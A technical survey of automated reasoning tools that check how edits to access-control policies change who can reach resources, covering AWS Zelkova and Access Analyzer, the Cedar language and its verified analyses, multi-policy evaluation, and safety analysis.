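Suppose Y is meant to replace X. Like SecGuru, Zelkova checks whether anyone loses access by having a solver look for a request that satisfies $X \land \lnot Y$. X allows three kinds of request. A student fetching the exam satisfies Y, because Y's exception covers only the answers. A teaching assistant fetching either file also satisfies Y, because the exception covers only students. No request satisfies the formula, so X implies Y and nobody loses access.

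The opposite check looks for a request that satisfies $Y \land \lnot X$, and many requests do. Anyone, including a student, can now fetch ClassRoster.pdf. The exception applies only to requesters identified as students, so anyone not identified as a student can also fetch the exam answers. Y therefore does not imply X, and Y is the more permissive policy.

Together, the two checks yield all four comparison verdicts, but "incomparable" applies both to policies that agree except that each allows access to one file the other denies, and to policies that have nothing in common. The software company Stedi built its own version of Zelkova and added a third check, for whether any request satisfies both policies. Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023), in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, use this check to separate partial overlap from no overlap.

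### Patterns, addresses and missing information

For patterns with one or two asterisks, Zelkova uses simple tests of whether a name starts with, ends with or contains given text. For example, "cs2\*/Exam\*" becomes "starts with cs2 and contains /Exam". Some patterns need an extra condition. The name "abc" starts with "ab" and ends with "bc", but it does not match "ab\*bc" because the two parts would have to share a letter, so Zelkova also requires that the name is not "abc".

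With more asterisks, the tests are not enough because they don't check order. For "a\*b\*c\*d", they would require a name to start with a, contain b, contain c and end with d, but "acbd" passes all four with its letters in the wrong order. For such patterns, and for any pattern with a question mark, Zelkova uses regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns that captures order. It also needs them when a policy compares the same text twice, once matching capitalization and once ignoring it.

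Address ranges are easier. A condition that the request must come from 11.22.33.0/24 becomes

$$\text{ip} \;\&\; \text{0xFFFFFF00} = \text{0x0B162100}$$

The operation on the left sets the last 8 bits of the 32-bit address to zero, and the number on the right is 11.22.33.0 in hexadecimal. For the wider range 11.22.0.0/16, the operation sets the last 16 bits to zero. As in SecGuru, the solver can determine from the formulas that the first range lies inside the second.

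The most treacherous part of the language concerns information that a request may lack. AWS conditions test "condition keys", such as the private network that a request came from, and not every request has every key. Zelkova uses one variable for whether the key exists and another for its value. An ordinary equality condition then becomes

$$\text{exists} \land \text{value} = v$$

Other operators apply the test only if the key is there:

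$$\text{exists} \Rightarrow \text{value} = v$$

The second formula is true of every request that lacks the key. Backes and colleagues show the effect with two policies for a message queue. Both let anyone send a message if it comes from a source called "mytopic". The only difference is that the second puts the prefix "ForAllValues" in front of the comparison. A request that gives no source meets the prefixed condition, so an edit that adds the prefix lets anyone write to the queue.

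Missing information needs care in other policy languages too. ahelwer.ca (2022) describes a tool that uses the solver Z3 to compare roles in Teleport, a product that controls access to servers. Teleport refuses access if a server lacks a label that the role mentions, so the formula has to represent which labels a server has. At first the author specified only which labels had to be present. This was enough to compare two roles, but not to test whether a role admits a given user to a given server, because the solver could treat the server as having every possible label.

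### How hard the questions are

Wildcards make the problem Zelkova solves PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

Zelkova gives each question to several solvers at the same time and uses the first answer. In 2018 these were Z3, another general solver called CVC4, and Z3Automata, an extension that AWS wrote for regular expressions. The general solvers can fail on questions that look trivial. For example, neither could determine whether any name matches "ab\*b\*b\*b" but not "a\*b\*b\*b". None does, because every name that matches the first pattern also matches the second. A solver could also answer one formula quickly but never finish on a slightly different one.

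Backes and colleagues found that Z3Automata was rarely the fastest solver. It was fastest on only 525 of a million random questions that had a solution, and on none of a million questions that had no solution. In their experience, when no solution exists, the simple text tests already contradict each other, so the solver can ignore the complicated patterns.

On another million random questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policies and write out the result. It then received between a few million and tens of millions of questions a day. On a day with ten million, the slowest 1% would be 100,000 questions. Zelkova returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time or the policy contains something it cannot handle.

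Outsiders who built similar tools saw the same pattern, but their slowest comparisons took longer. On 1,000 randomly generated policies, Stedi's tool had a median time of 58 milliseconds and finished 90% of the comparisons within 265 milliseconds, but the slowest took 12.6 seconds. Jeon and colleagues also had cases that took a minute or more. They used regular expressions for every wildcard, which is simpler and exact but slower. A check that occasionally takes a minute is acceptable for a single company, but too slow for a cloud provider that runs it whenever a customer saves a policy.

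### From a thousand solver calls a day to a billion

Zelkova's solver calls grew within five years from about a thousand a day to a billion a day in 2022. Much of the growth came from a change in what AWS asked its customers to do, though faster solvers also helped.

Zelkova originally needed both a policy and a specification, meaning a statement of which access is acceptable. AWS found that most customers will not write specifications. Writing one takes a lot of work in advance, and the check returns only a yes or a no, which doesn't tell the customer whether the specification itself was right. So in 2019 AWS launched Access Analyzer for IAM (Identity and Access Management), its system for policies. The tool lists who outside a customer's account can reach each resource, and a person then judges whether that access is intended. The analysis runs again whenever a policy changes.

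This strongly supports Fisler and colleagues' argument that people can compare versions of a policy without formal requirements, because the old version is in effect an existing specification.

At this scale, AWS also found a problem with the solvers. It wanted to replace CVC4 with its successor, cvc5, and tested both on about 15,000 difficult questions with a 30-second limit. cvc5 answered some questions that CVC4 could not, but timed out on others that CVC4 could answer. Reordering the parts of a formula and renaming its variables, which doesn't change its meaning, could have the same effect.

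One AWS feature blocks access to storage that is open to the public, and to stay sound it must treat storage as public whenever the analysis fails to finish. If a solver upgrade caused a previously successful analysis to time out, a company could lose access to its own files without having edited anything. To prevent this, AWS added a later version of cvc5 alongside the older solvers. Verifying results can also be slow. Anyone can check a counterexample by evaluating both policies on it, but a solver's finding that none exists needs a proof, which takes time to produce and check.

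### CheckNoNewAccess

In November 2023, AWS announced checks that customers can run on a policy before they put it into use (*IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning*). The check for comparing versions, CheckNoNewAccess, takes the existing policy, the new policy and their type (identity or resource), according to AWS's reference page *CheckNoNewAccess*. An identity policy grants permissions to a user or role, while a resource policy controls access to something like a storage bucket.

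The check returns PASS if the new version allows no new access and FAIL if it might. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives an example in which the old policy lets people start and stop only virtual machines tagged with their user name. The new policy omits this condition, which adds access, so the check fails.

A failed check also returns the ID and position of a statement responsible. To find it, Access Analyzer runs Zelkova repeatedly with increasingly specific questions. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* explains that if several statements are at fault, the check returns only one at a time, and recommends fixing that one and running the check again. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes the same procedure in the online policy editor, which highlights the statement. Backes and colleagues had planned for Zelkova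 to return a concrete request as an explanation, but the response from CheckNoNewAccess has no field for one, so reviewers have to work out for themselves which requests the statement newly permits.

When Access Analyzer cannot determine whether a statement grants new access, it returns FAIL. AWS chose soundness over completeness for this check, so a PASS is strong evidence that an edit grants no new access, but a FAIL can be a false alarm and needs closer review.

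The check does not detect lost access. AWS suggests that security teams automatically approve policies that pass it. An edit that only removes access, like the clinic's under deny-overrides, would pass and could go live without review. In a hospital, wrongly removing access may be more dangerous than wrongly granting it.

A reviewer can find lost access by swapping the inputs, with the new version as the "existing" policy and the old version as the "new" one. A PASS then means that nobody has lost access. This works because the check only tests whether one policy's permissions lie within another's, so the "existing" policy need not be an earlier version. AWS publishes sample policies for that input that allow everything except, for example, changing the permissions on one sensitive bucket. The check then fails only for policies that grant that permission.

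Running the check in both directions gives the four verdicts, but two failures don't always mean that the versions are incomparable. Access Analyzer may have been unable to settle one of the questions. When the policies are swapped, the statement it returns comes from the old policy. For the clinic, it would return the rule that let nurses read all records, even though the new prohibition caused the lost access. AWS also charges for every check.

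CheckNoNewAccess uses only what is written in the two policies. It has no information about which accounts belong to a customer's organisation, so it cannot compare conditions that depend on this. It also has no information about which actions apply to which resources. Suppose a team writes a reference policy that forbids every storage action on a sensitive bucket. Some storage actions, such as listing all of one's buckets, do not apply to any particular bucket, so a policy must grant them on all resources. The check fails such a policy, even if it is harmless, because it appears to allow these actions on the sensitive bucket, although such requests can never occur. In the terms of the earlier sections, the check lacks an environment constraint, and the user cannot supply one.

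The check also compares only one policy with one other. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows that when access depends on several policies, combining Zelkova's separate answers can give the wrong result.

AWS has since added to the service without changing the comparison. At launch, the service could also check that a policy does not grant listed actions. AWS (2024) added checks for public access and for access to critical resources. In 2025, AWS extended the service to the regions in China (*Amazon IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks now available*) and brought more findings and checks to its US government regions (AWS, 2025). The 2026 documentation still describes no check for lost access. The abstract of fwd:cloudsec's *What would you ask a crystal ball for AWS IAM?* (2025) includes *What are the effects of this policy change?* among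 the basic questions that cloud-security professionals find hard to answer.

### Are formal guarantees necessary here?

In *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk at fwd:cloudsec, Kaushik (2022) presented a simplified imitation of Zelkova and argued that its formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". Kaushik still encouraged the audience to adopt such tools while being realistic about their value.

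AWS's figures partly support this. Most policies are simple enough for basic text tests, and the special solver for regular expressions was the fastest on only about one in 1,900 of the questions that had a solution. A short script that flags any statement open to everyone would have caught policy Y. It would also have caught the most interesting discovery at Stedi. Jeon and colleagues expected exactly three roles outside the customer's control to have access to stored files, but their tool found a fourth that could read every file but not write any. The role's policy contained a wildcard on a read action for all resources, which a text search could have found if someone had thought to run one.

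Wildcards are harder to compare. If an edit changes a policy's permitted resources from "logs/\*/eu/\*/public/\*" to "logs/\*/public/\*/eu/\*", a script that uses only the simple text tests would check both patterns in the same way. It would test whether the name starts with "logs/" and contains "/eu/" and "/public/", and so would report no change. But the new policy permits "logs/a/public/b/eu/c", which the old one did not. This error is dangerous because overestimating what the old policy permitted hides new access. Avoiding it requires an exact method, though for a single pattern an ordinary regular-expression algorithm would be enough, without an SMT solver.

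The message queue case is different. Both policies are open to everyone and both have a condition, so a script that flags every policy open to everyone would flag both, and one that accepts any policy with a condition would accept both. Somebody could add a special rule about "ForAllValues", but only after learning that the prefix lets through requests that lack the key. The logic is trivial for any solver. Zelkova catches the mistake because its developers wrote down exactly what each operator means, including for requests that lack the key.

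So the objection is plausible for a small company with simple policies and a person who reads every edit. It is much weaker for a system that approves edits automatically, because an edit wrongly marked PASS takes effect immediately, and weaker still for a provider that receives millions of questions a day. At the same conference, Jones reached the opposite conclusion to Kaushik's. Because there are so many permissions and ways to grant them, IAMSpy uses an SMT solver to prove whether a given requester can perform a given action.

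Kaushik also argued, more convincingly, that testing whether one policy is more permissive than another makes broad specifications hard to write. This matters because a verification is only as good as its specification. AWS itself provides an example in the reference policy that fails because of bucket-listing. Someone who only wants to know what an edit changed mostly avoids this problem, because both policies already exist.

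## A policy language designed to be compared

Zelkova's developers had to work with the existing AWS policy language, including its wildcards and missing keys. The designers of Cedar, a newer open-source policy language from AWS, could leave out features that would prevent an exact comparison. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe a translation from Cedar into SMT formulas that is sound, complete and decidable, and they know of no earlier policy language that had one. "Decidable" means that some procedure always finishes with a correct yes or no, though it may take a long time.

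### Rules without an order

A Cedar rule starts with "permit" or "forbid", names the requesters, actions and resources it covers, and may add conditions. (Cedar calls a single rule a "policy" and a collection of rules a "policy set".) Like the AWS language, Cedar always uses deny-overrides and denies anything that no rule permits, so reviewers and tools can ignore the order of rules in a file. Cedar can also skip rules that cannot apply to a request, which speeds up decisions without changing them.

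Authors lose the ability to override a prohibition, so an exception has to go inside the forbid rule itself.

### What a schema adds

A schema is a separate file that lists the types of requesters and resources in an application, the attributes of each type, and which actions apply to which types. Cedar's validator checks every rule against the schema and rejects, for example, a rule that reads an optional attribute without first testing whether the attribute is present.

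One Cloud Please shows what can happen without that test. A forbid rule blocks connections to an administrators' endpoint unless the request's "viaAdminNetwork" attribute is true. When a connection comes from anywhere else, the application omits the attribute instead of setting it to false. The rule then fails with an error, Cedar skips it, and a broader permit rule lets the connection through.

According to Cedar's documentation, validating policies against a schema is optional, and policies that fail validation can still run. But the exact translation into formulas covers only policies that pass, so a team that skips the schema loses the guarantees about comparisons.

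The schema also supplies many of the environment constraints that Margrave's users had to write by hand. For example, if the schema allows the read action only on lists, the solver excludes requests to read a user.

Every verdict therefore depends on the schema. In one of Cutler and colleagues' tests, two rules permit certain people to "write" to a code repository and to "triage" its issues. The new version merges them into one rule that permits any action in the set "write, triage". The two versions are equivalent until someone adds another action to the schema's "write" group. Only the merged rule covers the new action, so the versions now differ even though their text hasn't changed.

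### What authors cannot write

Cedar has no general loops. Rego, a popular policy language based on the logic language Datalog, allows more elaborate searches through data and lets policy writers define their own ways of combining rules. The drawback is that, as Cutler and colleagues point out, no procedure can decide in every case whether two Datalog programs are equivalent.

Even a simple loop can make a policy language impossible to analyse. A Cedar rule cannot check that every port number in a request is at least 8000, because the number of ports is not known in advance. Cedar's *Add basic all? and any? operators* (2023) proposed a way to write such conditions, inspired partly by AWS's "ForAllValues", the prefix that opened the message queue in the previous section. Cedar's developers accepted the proposal in November 2023, revised it to make it easier to analyse, and rejected it in May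 2024 after finding that the revised version was not analysable either. A narrower version that compared the members of a set only with constants might have been analysable and would have covered the port rule, but the developers were not sure that it would be useful enough.

Dates caused similar trouble. Cedar's 2024 design for dates has no clock or time zones, and a rule cannot work out the day of the week. To keep staff out of work documents at weekends, the application has to send the weekday with each request. Before this design, the developers had suggested sending ready-made facts such as "isWorkingHours". They acknowledge that sending such facts makes access harder to audit, because part of the logic moves from the policy into the application's code.

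It also means that change-impact analysis can't cover that logic. If a programmer extends "working hours" from 18:00 to 20:00 in the application, people gain two hours of access, but the policy file doesn't change, so any comparison will return "equivalent". Cedar's analysis is exact partly because Cedar leaves the difficult parts to the application.

It is hard to judge how much Cedar's restrictions limit the rules people can write in practice. Cutler and colleagues took two sample applications from OpenFGA, another policy language, and rebuilt them in Cedar. One is modelled on Google Drive and the other on GitHub, which they simplified so that each repository has a single owning organisation. They also translated a sample of AWS policies by hand "fairly directly". This is decent evidence that Cedar can express common kinds of access rules, but the language's designers picked the examples.

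### Splitting one rule into three

AWS released the Cedar Analysis tools with an example of an edit that was meant to change nothing. A photo-sharing application has a single rule. It permits users to view and comment on a photo if they own it, or if it is a PNG or JPEG file and is not private. To make the policy easier to read, a developer splits the rule into three:

1. Permit owners to view and comment on their photos.
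2. Permit everyone to view and comment on PNG and JPEG files.
3. Forbid everyone to view or comment on private files.

The tool reports "less permissive" for both viewing and commenting after the split, even though every part of the old condition reappears in the new rules.

Write $o$ for "the requester owns the photo", $i$ for "it is a PNG or JPEG file" and $p$ for "it is private". Then

$$\text{old} = o \lor (i \land \lnot p) \qquad\qquad \text{new} = (o \lor i) \land \lnot p$$

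In the old rule, "not private" limits only what people can do with other people's photos, but as a forbid rule it limits everyone, including owners. Requests that satisfy $\text{old} \land \lnot\text{new}$ lose access. This condition simplifies to $o \land p$, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. Nothing satisfies $\text{new} \land \lnot\text{old}$, so nobody gains access.

The tool outputs one row for each combination of requester type, action and resource type, which is more informative than one verdict for the whole edit. If an edit removed permission to view and added permission to comment, a single verdict would be "incomparable", whereas the rows would show how access changed for each action. But the rows contain no example of a request that changed, so the developer still has to work out that the owners are the ones affected.

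AWS's repair drops the forbid rule and adds an exception to rule 2, which now permits everyone to view and comment on PNG and JPEG files unless they are private. The tool proves that this version is equivalent to the original.

The developer could instead have kept the forbid rule and exempted owners from it. That version also makes the same decisions as the original:

$$(o \lor i) \land \lnot(p \land \lnot o) \;=\; o \lor (i \land \lnot p)$$

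A later edit can make the two repairs behave differently. Suppose the application later permits friends to see all of each other's photos. Friends could then see private photos under AWS's repair, but the forbid rule would still prevent this. The verdict for both repairs is "equivalent", so the developer has to choose between them on other grounds.

Merging rules can also introduce errors. In a to-do list application, one rule permits all users to create lists and to see the lists they own, and another forbids interns to create lists. Cutler and colleagues merge the two by adding an exception for interns to the permit rule. The exception applies to both actions, so interns can no longer see their own lists. The analysis returns a counterexample in which an intern called Aaron asks to see his lists. Limiting the exception to the "create" action fixes the problem.

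### Keeping the hierarchy free of cycles

Cedar calls users, teams, photos and other named objects "entities" and arranges them in a hierarchy. A user can belong to a team, which can belong to a larger team, and a rule can test whether someone is in a team directly or through other teams. No team can contain itself, even indirectly, but a solver applies this constraint only if the formula includes it.

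The condition "team A is in team B, and team B is in team A" can never hold, but a solver that is free to choose each team's ancestors can satisfy it by putting each team inside the other. The tool would then report a request that cannot occur.

An obvious remedy is to add a constraint that no team whatsoever is its own ancestor. Unfortunately, constraints on all possible teams make the problem undecidable, and the solver may time out or answer "unknown". Cutler and colleagues avoid this by noticing that a rule only ever examines a limited number of entities, which they call its footprint. They add constraints for those entities alone. In the example the footprint is A and B. Writing $\mathrm{anc}(t)$ for the set of ancestors of team $t$, the constraints include

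$$A \notin \mathrm{anc}(A) \qquad\qquad B \in \mathrm{anc}(A) \Rightarrow \mathrm{anc}(B) \subseteq \mathrm{anc}(A)$$

If each team is in the other, then $B$ is an ancestor of $A$, so all of $B$'s ancestors, including $A$ itself, must be ancestors of $A$. This contradicts the constraint on the left, so the solver now correctly finds no solution. A footprint can also contain descriptions such as "the requester" or "the list's readers", so the number of constraints depends on the rules, not on the number of users.

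### From an infinite solution to one request

Cutler and colleagues proved their translation correct on paper. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. SymCert has a symbolic compiler that turns rules into formulas, an authorizer that combines them, and an enforcer that adds the constraints on the hierarchy. A new component, the extractor, turns a solver's solution into a request that a person can read.

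The extractor is needed because a solution is infinite. The solver assigns attributes and ancestors to every entity that could exist, while an application stores only a finite number of entities.

Torlak's example is a learning platform with one rule, which permits anyone to take level-100 courses in the category "CS". The analysis checks whether this policy denies every request. It does not, and the solver's solution shows why. In this strange solution, every conceivable course is at level 100 and belongs to the categories "CS" and "All", and every category belongs to "All", including "All" itself. The constraints did not prevent this cycle because "All" is outside the rule's footprint.

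The extractor first repairs the hierarchy by keeping the ancestors the solver chose for entities in the footprint and removing all ancestors from every other entity, so "All" no longer contains itself. This cannot alter the decision, since the rule never examines those other entities.

The extractor then makes the solution finite. Solvers describe a function as a lookup table with a default value, so even an infinite solution explicitly mentions only a few entities. The extractor keeps only the entities that appear in the rules, the request or the tables. The result is a short counterexample in which Alice asks to take "Lean 101", a level-100 course in "CS" and "All".

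### What the proofs guarantee

Torlak proved that this analysis is sound and complete for well-formed requests. If the tool reports that a policy denies everything, the policy permits no well-formed request. Any request the tool returns is well formed, and the policy permits it.

The same guarantees hold for four other analyses. These check whether a policy permits every request, whether one policy permits every request that another does (the test used to reach the four comparison verdicts), whether two policies permit the same requests, and whether they have no permitted request in common.

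The theorems assume that the solver is correct and the inputs are well formed. The rules must fit the schema, the hierarchy must have no cycles, and the application's data must include every entity that the rules, the request or the data refer to. Torlak notes that without this last condition, almost any interesting property would fail on some request with missing data. An application that supplies only part of its data when it asks for a decision may therefore behave in ways the theorems don't cover.

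The proofs also cover only the Lean version, while AWS runs a version written in Rust. The developers compare the two every day on random inputs. Similar tests of Cedar itself had found nearly two dozen bugs by 2024, so the testing is worthwhile, but it is weaker than a proof.

### The cost of the proofs

An earlier attempt at the central proof, in a different proof language, reached about 8,000 lines for only part of Cedar and was difficult to maintain. It had to reason about the rule, its translation and the solver's solution all at once. Torlak separates the problem into two properties. Let $e$ be a rule's condition, $\hat{s}$ a symbolic description of many possible situations, $I$ a solver's solution, and $s$ the concrete situation that $I$ picks out. Then

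$$I(\mathrm{compile}(e, \hat{s})) \;=\; \mathrm{compile}(e, I(\hat{s})) \;=\; \mathrm{evaluate}(e, s)$$

The equality on the left, "interpretability", means that filling in the solver's values before translating the rule gives the same result as filling them in afterward. The equality on the right, "reducibility", means that with all the values filled in, translating the rule gives the same result as running it. Given both equalities, the proof that the compiler is correct takes four lines.

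SymCert took 505 person-hours of proof and 158 of modelling. After that, writing all five analyses took less than an hour, and proving them took seven hours. The proofs must also be extended when the language gains features. Extending SymCert to dates and times took eight days, and extending it to tags, which are labels attached to entities, took four.

Torlak tested a demonstration tool on eight example applications published by Cedar's developers. In every application, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. The tool found possible mistakes in three of the eight, where a rule was redundant or another rule made it pointless. None of the applications has more than 15 rules, so these results show that the method is fast on small policies. They are little evidence of how often it would catch an unintended change, because the tool examined rules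 within a single version.

Cutler and colleagues ran tests closer to an actual edit, comparing whole policy sets before and after a rewrite. The median comparison took 45 to 134 milliseconds, depending on the application and on whether the rewrite contained a mistake.

### Reading an alarm

Torlak describes Zelkova's encoding as sound but not complete, without giving a reason. A plausible reason is that the AWS language has nothing like Cedar's schema. Cutler and colleagues attribute Cedar's completeness partly to what the validator guarantees about every rule, and Zelkova has no such guarantees. The false alarm about listing storage buckets fits this explanation, because a Cedar schema could state that the listing action applies to accounts and not to buckets, and the solver would then never consider the impossible request. The AWS language's complexity is unlikely to be the reason, since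 Torlak also calls it much simpler than Cedar.

Someone who gets an alarm from Zelkova should therefore check whether the request could occur before changing the policy. Cedar's counterexamples include only requests that the schema allows, so this check is unnecessary if the schema describes the application correctly. However, the platform may have no course called "Lean 101" and no user called Alice, and the reader still has to decide whether a request like that one matters.

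## When access depends on several policies and on changing data

Cedar's tools can establish exactly how two versions of a policy differ, but access seldom depends on one policy alone. A request may also have to satisfy other policies, and the data that policies refer to changes from day to day. AWS describes its custom checks as "environment-agnostic" because they consider only the policies that a user submits. A reviewer who relies on such a check can therefore be wrong about who can open a file, even if the check compares the two versions correctly.

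### A role in one account, a bucket in another

Barnett and colleagues illustrate the problem with a role called Ace that requests a file from a storage bucket called Photo. (An AWS role is an identity that people or programs can take on.) Ace belongs to account 111, which controls its identity policy, and Photo belongs to account 222, which controls the bucket's resource policy.

| Case | Ace's identity policy | Photo's resource policy | Decision |
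| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | none | permits account 111 | deny |
| B | permits fetching from Photo | none | deny |
| C | permits fetching from Photo | permits account 111 | permit |

In case A, account 222 has opened the bucket to account 111, but nobody in account 111 has passed this access on to Ace. In case B, Ace's account has given Ace permission to use a bucket it doesn't own, but the bucket's owner has not agreed. In case C, Photo's policy still doesn't mention Ace. It grants access to account 111 as a whole, and that account's administrator delegates the access to Ace. This lets a company share files with another company without knowing who works there.

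Suppose Ace has no identity policy when account 222 first edits the Photo bucket's policy to allow access. Comparing the old and new bucket policies shows new access, although Ace still can't read the files. Later, an administrator in account 111 gives Ace the missing permission, and Ace can read them. The bucket policy is the same before and after this second change, so comparing its versions would return "equivalent".

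The early warning is the useful one for the owner of Photo. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that the tool's analysis of outside access deliberately ignores what other accounts contain, both to protect those customers' privacy and because owners should know about potential access even if nobody can use it yet.

The effect of an edit can also depend on whether the requester and the resource are in the same account. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, when they are, permission from either one's policy is enough unless one of the policies explicitly denies the request. If Ace and Photo shared an account and Photo's policy named Ace, deleting the permission from Ace's identity policy would not change Ace's access, whereas the same deletion across two accounts would remove it. The verdict on the edited identity policy is "less permissive" in both cases.

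AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* describes a developer, Carlos, who tries to save a file to a log bucket in another account. His role's policy forbids all access to log buckets. If an administrator replaced this prohibition with a permission, a comparison of the old and new versions of the role's policy would find new access. But Carlos still couldn't save the file, because the other account has no policy on the bucket that grants him access.

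### Why separate answers are not enough

Analysing each policy separately with Zelkova and then combining the answers may be misleading. For requests from Ace (full name "111/Ace"), the separate answers are as follows.

| Case | Does the identity policy permit Ace? | Does the resource policy permit Ace? | Actual decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | no | no | deny |
| B | yes | no | deny |
| C | yes | no | permit |

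In case C, Photo's policy permits "111", which is a different name from "111/Ace", so Zelkova correctly finds that this policy alone does not permit Ace. Cases B and C therefore have the same pair of answers but different decisions, so no formula that uses only these two answers can get both right. Requiring two yeses would wrongly deny case C, and accepting one would wrongly permit case B.

The missing information is whether Photo's policy would permit the request if account 111 itself had made it. Write $I(x)$ and $R(x)$ for "the identity policy permits requester $x$" and "the resource policy permits requester $x$". If neither policy explicitly denies the request, AWS permits it when

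$$I(\text{Ace}) \land \big(R(\text{Ace}) \lor R(\text{111})\big)$$

$R(\text{111})$ is false in case B and true in case C, which separates them.

### A model of the whole authorization engine

Barnett and colleagues built a tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, that applies this idea to every type of AWS policy. It translates each policy with Zelkova and uses a small special-purpose language to describe how AWS combines them. To represent delegation, it runs Zelkova on the same policy several times with different requesters, such as the role and then its account. The result is one SMT formula that is true for exactly the requests the combined policies permit.

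The developers chose a level of detail between AWS's program code and its documentation. The code handles about a billion decisions per second, and its optimisations would make the formulas hard to solve. The documentation is too loose to compare with the code line by line.

They tested the model on about 1,500 generated cases covering the possible combinations of policy types and, for each policy, whether it permits the request, explicitly denies it or doesn't cover it. The model and the real engine agreed on every case. A third program, written from the official documentation, got two kinds of case wrong, and AWS corrected the documentation. One kind involved a way of denying everyone except a named requester, which interacts badly with permissions boundaries, policies that cap what a user or role can do.

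This is strong evidence, but not proof, of how the engine combines policies. The tests don't vary how each policy is written, because the developers relied on earlier testing of Zelkova for that. The engine's code is also secret, so outsiders can't check the line-by-line match.

Including all the policies adds little time. On a million real requests, the median response took 182 milliseconds, and 99% took no more than 349 milliseconds. An AWS security tool had merged identity policies with organisation-wide limits in its own way before passing them to Zelkova. On 3,819 of the tool's requests, the new model gave the same answers and took about 100 milliseconds longer on average. A careful hand-made merge can evidently work for two policy types. The security team switched to the new model anyway, partly because it had passed the tests against the engine. The team could then add resource policies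 to its analysis.

### Checking a limit before it applies to everyone

An organisation with many AWS accounts can set service control policies, which limit the permissions those accounts can grant. One edit to such a policy may change access for thousands of people whose own policies stay the same.

Amazon uses the multi-policy model to check proposed limits before applying them. Its tool combines the new limits with the identity policies of the people and programs they affect, then checks that the limits don't allow access that should never exist. Unlike CheckNoNewAccess, it also checks for lost access, making sure the limits don't block permissions that Amazon's applications need.

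Like any check against stated requirements, this one can miss the loss of a permission that nobody listed, such as one that a rarely used program needs. Comparing everyone's combined permissions before and after the edit would reveal the loss, but Barnett and colleagues do not describe such a comparison.

Since June 2025, AWS's Access Analyzer has been able to list which users and roles within an organisation can reach selected storage and databases, taking several types of policy into account (AWS, 2025). It analyses the resources daily, so a customer may learn how an edit interacts with other policies only after the edit is live. It also doesn't work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles.

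### Access that changes without an edit

Even a perfect model of all the policies leaves out changes in the data they use. If the clinic hires one of its contractors as a nurse, that person can now write open records. If a clerk marks an open record as sealed, the new policy under deny-overrides stops everyone from reading it. And if contractors may read records only until 18:00, they lose access every evening.

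$P(q,E)$ is the decision that policy $P$ gives on a question $q$, such as "may Dana read record 12?", when the facts are $E$. Change-impact analysis compares $P_{old}(q,E)$ with $P_{new}(q,E)$. When only the facts change, from $E$ to $E'$, the analysis must compare $P(q,E)$ with $P(q,E')$, because someone who can change a record from sealed to open can grant access without permission to edit the policy. Comparing the old and new policies would find no difference, since they are the same.

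These changes are common. *MOHAWK* (Jayaraman, Tripunitara and colleagues, 2013) notes that people's role assignments change more often than the roles' permissions. AWS policies can also depend on whether an account belongs to an organisation, so an account that joins one may gain access to resources even though nobody has edited those resources' policies.

The data that a policy depends on can also differ between accounts. In *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, Shevrin and Margalit (2023) describe a policy that someone had apparently copied from one AWS account to another. It explicitly denied certain actions to a role, but it still contained the first account's number, so the denial did not apply to the role of the same name in the second account. Comparing the original statement with the copy would not reveal this problem, because the two are identical.

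### Policies that change the facts

Margrave does not represent how facts change over time. *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2006) addresses this, using two candidate policies for a scientific conference. The first lets reviewers review their assigned papers and, during the committee's meeting, read the scores of any paper they have reviewed. The second lets them review any paper with which they have no conflict of interest, but they can read its scores only if they have reviewed it and still have no conflict. If the chair discovers a conflict after a reviewer submits a review, only the first policy still lets the reviewer read the paper's scores.

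Dougherty and colleagues represent the conference software as a set of states, each with its own facts, such as who has reviewed which paper. Events lead from one state to another. If the policy denies a request to submit a review, the facts stay the same, so an edit to the policy can change which states the system reaches.

When access depends on changing data, an edit can have delayed effects. Suppose an edit to the assignment-based policy lets reviewers review any paper. Comparing decisions under the same facts shows a change only in who can submit reviews, because the edit leaves the rule about reading scores untouched. But a reviewer can now gain access to any paper's scores by submitting a hasty review of it.

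An analysis that Dougherty and colleagues call "goal reachability" can find this. It tests whether the system can ever reach a state in which, for example, a reviewer can read the scores of a paper outside their assignments. If assignments are permanent and the software has no other way to record a review, the edit makes such a state reachable.

Dougherty and colleagues also define a comparison that considers only reachable states. The new policy "contains" the old one if, in every state reachable under the old policy, it permits everything the old one permitted and adds no denials. When the new policy does not contain the old one, the analysis returns a request and the events that lead to it. The drawback is that someone has to model the application as well as the policy. They left the full list of changed decisions for future work.

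### Which permissions could arise later

Goal reachability belongs to an older line of research called safety analysis, which studies what a system could eventually permit after a series of allowed changes. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) modelled a system as a table of rights and a set of commands that can add or remove them. They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether someone could eventually acquire a given right.

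More restricted systems are easier to analyze. *Beyond Proof-of-compliance* (Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, 2005) showed that the main security questions are decidable for a family of languages in which people delegate access to each other. *Toward Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2008) showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete for a standard scheme of roles and administrators, as are Zelkova's questions about wildcards.

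Jha and colleagues use a bank as an example. Its employees can be loan officers or cashiers but not both, and moving someone between these jobs must take at least two administrators. The analysis shows that Bob, a loan officer, could not become a cashier if two of the three administrators, Alice and Adam, took no part, because only Adam can remove him from his present role. The bank learns from this whom it has to trust, which it could not learn from a list of Bob's current permissions.

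An edit can look more serious in safety analysis than in change-impact analysis. For example, letting one more person assign roles may add only one line to the change set, yet make many other permissions reachable. Shevrin and Margalit applied the idea to AWS, where a role without access to some data may be able to gain it by changing other roles or policies. They tested their tool on a large financial institution's accounts and estimated that about half of the tool's findings needed fixing.

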